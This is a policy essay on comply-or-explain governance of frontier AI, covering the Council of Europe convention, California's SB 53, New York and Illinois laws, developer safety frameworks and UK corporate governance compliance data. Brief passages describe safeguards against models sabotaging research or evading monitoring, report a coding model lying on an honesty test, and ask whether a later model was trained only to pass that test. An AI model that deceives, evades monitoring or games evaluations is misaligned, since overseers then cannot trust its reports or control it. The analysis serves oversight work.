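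Some in the Council of Europe had wanted more than this. Its parliamentary assembly, PACE, has always held that such a treaty should cover private actors. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the text's treatment of public and private uses of AI to the setting in which states negotiated it. The drafters hoped that parties that initially take the second route would develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves.

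Only three declarations exist under Article 3(1)(b) of the first AI treaty, and *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces them in full. Norway commits in one sentence to applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU by implementing its AI Act, whose requirements readers can look up. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" to fulfil its obligation in a manner consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. It names no measure, and its declaration is boilerplate that any government could file, although Ukraine filed it in wartime and may yet replace it with something more specific.

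The other eighteen signatories have filed nothing about companies and need not do so until they ratify. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the convention's 21 signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. China has not signed and took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invited it with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

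The convention is not in force as of December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a wait of at least three months. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and by 23 October no other signatory had. Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

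Once in force, Article 24 will require each party to report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public bodies and companies. The parties will report to each other through a Conference of the Parties, which will choose the format. The conference can identify problems, make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably. It cannot reject a declaration or penalise an empty report, and it has no fixed schedule of meetings. The first reports are very unlikely to be due before 2029.

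### One obligation on its way to a developer

Under Article 16, parties must adopt or maintain measures that, "where appropriate", require testing of AI systems before their first use and again after significant changes. A frontier developer preparing to release a new model would notice such a requirement, but the duty could fail at any of six points before it reaches the people who would run the tests.

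1. The developer's home state may never ratify. The United States signed on the first day, in September 2024, and a signature alone does not oblige a government to carry out a treaty.
2. The activity may be outside the treaty. National defence is excluded altogether, and a party need not apply the convention to work that protects its national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is excluded too, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model still in training would mostly be exempt, although the drafters expected that systems released after such research would in principle have to comply, in their design and development as well.
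3. The state may declare that it will use "other appropriate measures" for companies, and these may be voluntary.
4. A state that does apply Article 16 to companies can still decide that testing is not "appropriate" for this kind of system. It can also decide that its existing law is enough, since the convention lets parties "adopt or maintain" measures.
5. The legislature may write the wrong test into national law. The article concerns risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A statute that required developers to check their models for discrimination, and ignored help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would look like a respectable way to implement it.
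6. The national supervisor may not act. Article 26 calls for independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources, but each government picks the body and sets its budget.

These losses compound. As an illustration, if the duty had a 70% chance of surviving each step, it would reach the developer intact about 12% of the time. The steps are not really independent, since a government that cares enough to ratify early is also more likely to legislate properly, but a failure at any step would still stop the duty altogether.

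The convention is more closely tied to developers' obligations in the EU, which has ratified it and chosen the stricter route for companies. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. But the Act dates from June 2024, almost two years before the EU ratified the convention, and developers would owe those evaluations even if the convention had never existed. At most, the convention makes it more awkward for the EU to weaken the Act. If the EU weakened the Act so far that it no longer gave effect to the convention, the EU would have to change a public declaration or be in breach.

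### Would a future AI treaty do better with explanations?

Most proposed AI treaties are stricter than comply-or-explain. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals published since 2023 and examine five processes that could support them: building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives. None of the five is a duty to explain non-compliance. They also propose their own treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of every model trained with more than a set amount of computation and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

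The proposal closest to the aviation model is in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which describes an international organisation that would set standards for national AI regulation, help governments meet them and monitor whether they do. Its cited precedents are ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. These bodies monitor whether governments adopt the recommended rules, and some also check whether governments enforce them. The proposal doesn't include a formal right to depart from the standards and explain why, but one would be simple to add.

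Such a clause might combine features of the three older treaties. States would agree on a testing standard for frontier models. A state whose law differed from the standard would have sixty days to notify the organisation, as in aviation, and would have to give its reasons, as in the health regulations. States that refused to join would have to report what prevented them, as in the ILO, if some organisation to which they already belonged could demand the report. Auditors would visit the states that reported no differences.

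The best argument for letting states depart from a treaty's standard if they explain why is that nobody yet knows what the standard should be. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a ten-thousandfold range. Their proponents also expect to revise the thresholds as algorithms become more efficient, and one pair of researchers would do so every couple of months. The tests are also immature. Small changes in how an evaluator words a question can alter a model's results considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute does not think that evaluations can currently certify a system as safe. A rigid treaty would probably fix the wrong number and then need every party's consent to correct it. With a right to depart, governments could agree on a provisional standard now, and the reasons given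 for each departure would be evidence about where the standard was wrong.

Explanations are also less intrusive than inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability until it can be done safely. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, but accepts this risk on the grounds that a race to build such AI would be more dangerous. Governments that do not share this view might still agree to exchange written reasons.

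The main objection is that the clause would permit the conduct that the other parties fear. If a state lets a developer skip tests for biological weapons capability, it endangers everyone, and explaining the decision does not protect them. Poor aircraft maintenance, by contrast, mostly endangers people on the state's own aircraft, and its neighbours can refuse to let those aircraft land. Scholefield and colleagues point out that AI harms cross borders and that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. A government worried about losing a race could explain nearly any departure by saying that its rival would not wait, and its rival could give the same explanation.

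This objection seems decisive for the few rules where a single departure could be catastrophic, which need to be prohibitions backed by verification. It is much weaker for the larger number of rules on matters such as how developers report incidents or how long outside evaluators have access to a model. One country's departure from these rules is usually tolerable for a while, and it is useful for other countries to know about it.

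Even for those rules, the pressure that works in aviation may not work for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises the possibility that future regulations will restrict access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. That could put pressure on countries that import their AI. But the United States and China train most of the leading models themselves, so their explanations matter most and they would lose the least from being cut off.

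## Safety rules that developers write and revise themselves

Vistry's board could depart from Provision 9 but could not rewrite the provision. If the company had written its own governance code, the board could have deleted the provision, combined the posts of chair and chief executive, and still reported full compliance. Frontier developers are in roughly that position because the international codes and treaties leave the details open. The most detailed rules on which tests to run, what counts as too dangerous and which safeguards to add are in each developer's own safety framework.

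The comply-or-explain argument assumes a code that specifies definite conduct. A company that writes its own code can avoid declaring a departure by wording the rule loosely or changing it first. Changing the rule adds another option to the earlier cost comparison, at a cost r that covers drafting the amendment and facing criticism. In the invented example where compliance was the best choice, complying cost 10, explaining poorly cost 21 and lying cost 30. A developer that can amend the rule for 3 will do that instead. Harsher penalties for departures or lies would make no difference, because the developer commits neither. Only raising r would, for example by requiring developers to justify changes publicly.

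### How California makes a framework binding

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, legally requires frameworks that developers used to publish voluntarily. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

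The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A developer could meet the duty by writing a framework that commits it to very little, which would also be the easiest kind to follow.

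A developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, whatever its reasons, and the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. But the developer can change the framework, and for a "material modification" it only has to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

The duty to justify changes has gaps. Like the FCA's listing rule, SB 53 sets no standard for the reasons. The deadline falls after the change, so a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under it and publish its reasons up to a month later. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether it owes an explanation.

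SB 53 limits secrecy more than the Seoul commitments do. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

To get the bill passed, its sponsors dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's analysis. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annual revenue, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in less than half an hour. Fines for several violations would total more, and a court finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

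### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of the Californian text, including the 30-day justification. Under the act, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) take this to mean that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does. The penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, which is a tenth of the original figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

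New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services with power to make rules under the Act. The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask companies for fuller frameworks without waiting for the legislature. It is less clear whether the office could tell them which safeguards to adopt. The law applies to developers based elsewhere, since it covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York.

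Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as generally similar to the other two laws, but with a yearly independent audit. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor's report to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and explain "its rationale". Since following the framework is one of those requirements, someone outside the company would have to record its departures from the framework and the reasons for them. But the auditor would still be checking the company against rules that the company wrote.

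### OpenAI and the safeguards it said it did not need

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, and a rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers. Before large-scale use inside the company, it also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging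 research or getting around monitoring.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, calls the model's launch the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the misalignment safeguards were missing. OpenAI had a system that monitored all internal use of its Codex models through its standard tools, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report on internal risks that its framework describes.

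OpenAI answered that the rule did not apply. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

The 2025 wording partly supports OpenAI. The framework has a table that lists each risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, but the safeguards column lists the misalignment requirement without that condition. One can argue that a safeguard only needs to cover the risk beside it, but a reader looking up what High cyber capability requires would find a plain instruction. Gallagher, who writes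 for the Midas Project, reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

Outsiders can compare the two versions of the rule, but they can hardly check OpenAI's reasons for preferring the narrower one. Evidence of what its staff meant in April 2025, if any exists, would be in drafts and internal messages. It is also hard to establish whether the model lacks long-range autonomy, because OpenAI said it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the judgement of internal experts backed up these substitutes. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy to a list of "research categories" because its understanding of the danger was still immature. Ten months later, the exemption depended on whether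 the model had this capability.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that it was. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as sufficient reason to leave the misalignment safeguards off. The US government's testers reported that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Specialists were running the tests, so this doesn't prove that the model could act alone, but it makes the looser standard for autonomy harder to defend.

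OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. SB 53 has an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court could still have to decide what the disputed rule meant. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

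OpenAI also called its note a clarification, which avoided the question of whether it had modified the framework and owed a formal justification. But it published an explanation on the day of release, sooner than the law would have required. Unlike anything the Vistry board offered, the explanation was specific enough for critics to check against the old text.

### Thresholds with and without numbers

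Disputes of this kind are much shorter when the framework sets a numerical threshold. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

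Outsiders could assess that reason. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it writes and runs code with little supervision. xAI could reply that a test of honesty in conversation is a poor guide to how a coding tool behaves. Either way, the problem became apparent within days because of the number. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The score alone doesn't show whether xAI made the model more honest or only trained it until it passed.

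Google's framework sets a looser condition for new evaluations, promising them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later that it had run additional ones, which confirmed that the updated model was safe to launch. The increase looks material, but the framework's wording doesn't oblige Google to treat it as such.

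### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to consist of promises to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic openly changed the policy by publishing version 3.0, which, Gallagher reports, no longer contains the commitment to pause development if the company cannot meet the safety thresholds.

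Anthropic's staff gave two reasons for revising its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have meant a commercially devastating slowdown, so the people testing a model had a strong reason to find that it hadn't crossed one. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

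Anyone can check that Anthropic's rivals have kept releasing models, but Kaplan's reason depends on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have done any good, which is much harder to check. Outsiders can't verify Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but it is embarrassing for the company, which makes it more believable than most corporate explanations. It also fits the cost comparison. When compliance becomes extremely expensive, developers are tempted to read the evidence falsely or generously, so a strict rule can produce worse measurements than a mild one.

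The change may not have fallen under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher's employer campaigns on this subject and is not a neutral reader, but Anthropic is not the only developer to keep a compliance document separate from its main safety policy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations in California and under the EU Code. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

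If the legal duty attaches only to the second document, a developer can change or break a promise that appears only in the first without having to justify it to California. The developer still could not lawfully mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could have good-faith reasons to keep two documents, since its lawyers would advise against putting an experimental promise where breaking it could cost $1 million. The Cadbury Committee had feared that a statute would have a similar effect.

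### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks make the developer's safeguards depend on other companies' conduct. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the new framework, it may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

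OpenAI's framework also contains a much stricter rule, which requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A passage a few pages later makes this rule conditional, but someone who read only the table of thresholds would think it was unconditional.

The rival clause has a reasonable argument behind it. If anyone can already use another company's model to plan a cyberattack, OpenAI protects few people by holding back an equally capable one, and it loses customers and influence to a less careful company. But a second dangerous model usually still adds some risk, because attackers can switch to it if the first developer tightens its safeguards, and competition may make both models cheaper.

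OpenAI said it would make this adjustment only after confirming that the risk had really changed, and that it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public acknowledgement resembles a duty to explain, and outsiders could easily check part of the explanation because a rival's release is public. Checking whether the rival's model is as dangerous as OpenAI says, and how good its safeguards are, would take testing that outsiders may not be able to do. The rival might have a similar clause. Each company could then truthfully cite the other as its reason for weakening safeguards, and both could keep weakening them without breaking their own rules.

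### Who should write the rules

The best defence of letting developers write their own rules is that they know the most about their models and that any early rule will need correcting. Gallagher, a critic of the present system, accepts that developers had the deepest technical understanding and that ordinary regulation could not keep up. Dean Ball, a policy commentator whom Gallagher cites, regards SB 53's open-endedness as arguably a strength for this reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". The report also warned that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

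Some revisions look like learning. In April 2025 OpenAI split a category called "model autonomy" into three because it had come to think that a model that speeds up AI research poses a different danger from one that copies itself or acts alone for long periods. If a legislature had written the older category into law, OpenAI might have spent a year testing for the wrong thing. Regulators would also want to know about the pressure on Anthropic's evaluators that Karnofsky describes before they copied the old policy into a statute.

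None of this requires each company to have the last word on its own rules. The Cadbury Committee also drew on people who knew how boards worked, but no company could edit the resulting code. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a specialist non-profit body writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods. Either arrangement would keep much of the expertise while making it harder for a developer to change a rule just before a release.

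A minimum set from outside can also change what companies put in their frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk of persuasion outside that framework, through measures such as its usage rules. However, the EU Code includes harmful manipulation among the risks that its signatories must assess, as Kodama and Chen note. OpenAI signed the Code, and its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation. A subject that OpenAI had removed from one safety framework therefore returned in another, although "persuasion" and "harmful manipulation" do not mean quite the same thing, and how much testing has resulted is a separate question.

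A minimum standard could leave some thresholds open and still require a developer to publish a loosened rule before releasing a model under it, keep the old wording beside the new, and treat a "clarification" as a change if it removes a safeguard. California could also build on its existing requirement that a framework describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If a good outside standard existed, the legislature could create a true comply-or-explain rule by requiring developers to identify where their frameworks fall short of that standard and explain why.

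The main risk of a common minimum standard is that it becomes obsolete or that the largest companies shape it to suit themselves. A bad common rule would also affect every developer, not just the one that wrote it. These are good reasons to leave the measurement of capabilities fairly open for now, but much weaker reasons to let a developer decide after the fact whether its own safeguards were compulsory.

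The US federal government has mostly moved away from requiring developers to meet an external minimum standard. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the Californian and New York laws could be prime targets. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 call on Congress to override state laws on AI development. According to Gallagher, the recommendations propose no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards to replace those laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

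In July 2026, the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The framework was officially voluntary, but Mowshowitz thought it was mandatory in practice. The September accord with the White House let each company set its own standards for controls. If Congress overrode the state laws on the terms proposed in March, a developer could rewrite its own safety framework without having to tell anyone why.

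## Whether companies that claim compliance really comply

The argument for comply-or-explain depends on companies admitting when they depart from a code. British listed companies are a good test of this, because each must state every year whether it followed the UK Corporate Governance Code, and its annual report often contains enough detail to check. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020) examined a sample of 100 companies, 58 of which reported full compliance. Most of those 58 had left out at least one departure, according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022).

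The most common omission concerned pensions. Under Provision 38, executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce. The 2020 review found that 43 of the companies claiming full compliance either had not aligned their directors' pensions or set a date for doing so, or had not fully disclosed the arrangements. Some of the companies with incomplete disclosure may have complied, so the number of real departures may be somewhat lower than 43.

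The length of a chair's service is easier to check. Provision 19 limits it to nine years from the chair's first appointment to the board. The FRC cited a count by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, which found 48 companies whose chair had passed the limit, only 31 of which reported it. In guidance from February 2021, the FRC mentioned a company that had not acknowledged departing from the provision even though its chair had been on the board for over 20 years.

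Some of these companies probably made honest mistakes. The pension provision was new, and many executives had contracts that predated it. Other provisions contain several requirements. Provision 41, for example, lists seven things a company should report about its pay committee's work, and a company that covers six may believe it has complied. An honest mistake seems less likely in the case of the chair who had served for 20 years. The FRC also found companies that claimed to have complied except where their report stated otherwise, so readers had to search a long document for the exceptions.

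Reporting improved after the FRC complained. The number of companies claiming full compliance fell from 58 in 2020 to 36 in 2021 and 27 in 2022, though the sample changed each year. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) provides a better measure of honesty because it looked only at companies that had not yet aligned their pensions. Of these, 43% declared the departure, up from 16% a year earlier, but more than half still did not.

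The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) found only a small number of undeclared departures, far fewer than the year before. It is unclear how much more honest companies had become, because they also had less to hide after many of the old pension contracts had ended or changed. The FRC's March 2026 guidance mentions false claims of compliance, but this is weak evidence about recent reports because the wording closely follows the 2021 guidance.

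All these figures are minimums. The FRC worked mainly from what companies had published, so it could catch a report that contradicted itself but not one that described a thorough risk review that never took place. Most of what one would want to know about an AI developer likewise cannot be checked from its published reports.

### Why a false claim can be the cheapest option

A company that falsely claims compliance looks the same as one that complied, so it avoids the attention that explaining a departure would draw. In 2024, companies told the FRC they worried that explaining would lead shareholders to vote against them. The FRC acknowledged that some investors and proxy agencies, which advise shareholders on how to vote, base their policies on compliance with the Code. If they apply those policies mechanically, even a company with an excellent reason for a departure would do better not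 to disclose it.

Falsely claiming compliance carries little risk by comparison. The FRC draws its random sample of 100 from a pool that includes the 350 largest listed companies and many smaller ones, so any one company has less than a 30% chance of being sampled each year. The reviews quote bad statements without naming the companies that made them. The FCA could still act, since a false statement breaks its listing rules, but a company has to weigh that possibility against shareholder votes it expects to lose.

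As the earlier cost comparison showed, raising only the penalty for poor explanations makes lying relatively more attractive. Complying is cheaper than lying only if the chance of detection is greater than the cost of complying divided by the penalty for lying. If complying costs 10 and the penalty for lying is 100, the chance of detection must be above 10%. If the penalty is 5, lying is cheaper even when detection is certain.

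This matters for frontier developers because delay is expensive for them. Suppose waiting a month for outside testing would cost a developer $20 million. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even a developer certain to be caught would gain from a single false claim, unless lawsuits, lost customers and other consequences cost another $19 million. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the total penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter the false claim.

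Companies probably interpret vague rules in their own favour more often than they lie outright about complying. A company that does this can say it acted in good faith, so the penalty is small even if someone notices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly set the criteria for their own compliance. For example, the EU Code specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant.

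One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused to carry out a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether it could have done so. OpenAI assumed it could and counted refusals as successes. This is the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But another developer could count the same refusals as failures, get a lower score for dangerous capabilities, and truthfully report that its model was below its threshold.

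Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office, which supervises these developers for the EU, maintain a public list of the points at which they must make such judgements. Each developer would report what it decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office could then see which companies consistently decided differently from the others, without having to prescribe an answer. This would make generous readings easier to spot, but it would do little about a developer that reported its decisions falsely.

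### How Germany penalises a false declaration

German law gives shareholders a way to act on an incorrect declaration. Under section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management and supervisory boards of a listed company must declare every year that the company has followed, and is following, the recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code, or say which ones it has not followed and why. Because the declaration also covers current practice, the boards must correct it if that practice changes during the year.

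The leading case involved Deutsche Bank. The media entrepreneur Leo Kirch was suing the bank and its former chief executive, Rolf Breuer, over an interview in which Breuer had cast doubt on Kirch's creditworthiness. Breuer had since become chair of the supervisory board and so had a conflict of interest. The German Code recommended that supervisory boards report such conflicts to the shareholders' meeting. The bank's boards had declared that they followed this recommendation, but the supervisory board had not reported Breuer's conflict as recommended.

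In February 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that shareholders could challenge the annual vote formally approving the boards' conduct if the company's declaration of compliance was wrong. This applies only if the error is not minor and the board members knew or should have known about it. In a second case that September, the court added that the missing information has to matter to a shareholder who judges the question objectively. In 2018 it ruled that an incorrect declaration does not invalidate the election of supervisory board members.

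The penalty is fairly mild, because the approval vote does not protect directors from claims for damages anyway, and losing it mostly brings them embarrassment and legal fees. The German approach probably does more to detect false claims of compliance. A shareholder who attends the meeting and objects can bring a case, and one who already has a grievance, as Kirch did, has a strong reason to read the declaration closely. Boards can protect themselves by declaring a departure whenever they are unsure what a recommendation requires. Some of these declarations may be unnecessary, but they do much less harm than false claims of compliance.

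Few outsiders have a comparable right against an AI developer. SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's Attorney General, so a customer or rival who spots a false claim can only report it. After an accident, however, the victims could sue for negligence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that American courts may already consider voluntary AI standards when deciding what care a developer should have taken. They cite a 1932 ruling on a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

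If victims sued a developer that had falsely claimed to follow a testing standard, the developer would find it hard to call the standard unreasonable, having publicly accepted it as reasonable. But the victims would have to show that the missing test contributed to the harm, and they could sue only after the harm had happened.

### Scoring AI companies from public evidence

Several research groups have tried to measure how well AI companies keep their voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies on the eight pledges that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards. The pledges covered matters such as testing before release, protecting model weights from theft, labelling AI-generated content and reporting what models can and cannot do. The researchers turned them into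 a detailed rubric and gave each company credit for behaviour it had publicly disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, appears to have scored lowest, at about 13%. The average was 54% in the version Wang and colleagues published at a conference and 52% in another. These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the companies have since released several generations of models and signed other commitments.

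Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, because the rubric counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to publish their defences. The pledges also did not require companies to declare compliance item by item, so a company that scored zero had often made no specific claim that could be false.

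In late 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French research organisation SaferAI assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers estimated that a company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would reach 52%. The scores cover only what the companies promised, so a developer could score well and then ignore its own framework.

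The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. Its December 2025 edition gave 13 companies scores out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average fell to 40 from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had added harder questions and new companies. Most of the large frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead.

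Such scores reward disclosure, but disclosure also gives critics more to check. OpenAI had the best score on the White House pledges, yet it was later publicly accused of breaking its own framework, largely because of what it had written in a system card. A developer that published a one-page summary would have been much harder to accuse. British companies that explain their departures similarly complain that doing so exposes them to criticism from shareholders.

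### Who could check a developer's claim

Someone with access to the model, the records or the staff can find out much more than a researcher who only reads websites. The main sources of such evidence are outside evaluators, auditors, whistleblowers and incident reports, which cover rather different claims.

Having an outside evaluator test a model is the most direct way to check a claim that the model cannot help build a weapon or that its safeguards resist attack. It is of little use for checking whether the developer protects the model's weights or follows its own procedures. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories of the EU Code should use qualified external evaluators for each new frontier model. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access, and they may also need access to the model's internal reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. Developers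 can limit this access where it would endanger the model's security. They do not need an outside evaluator for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

Developers often pay these evaluators, so an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to please the developer. Kierans and colleagues add that companies tend to hire them to test the finished product, which leaves out anything that went wrong during development. Taxpayers fund government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but these testers may still depend on developers for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and both decisions were apparently Anthropic's to make.

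An auditor who examines records and interviews staff can discover that a company skipped a test it claims to have run. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. An auditor can read trade secrets in confidence, but the public then has to trust the auditor's summary. A yearly audit may also come many months after customers have started using a model.

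Audits work best where companies have to keep good records. Kierans and colleagues describe how aviation standards require developers to document safety-critical software throughout its life, so that authorities can trace its development and testing. They also warn that paperwork can hide problems. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures while overlooking what two researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge". An auditor of an AI company who confirms that a risk assessment exists, without asking whether anyone acted on it, would miss the same kind of failure.

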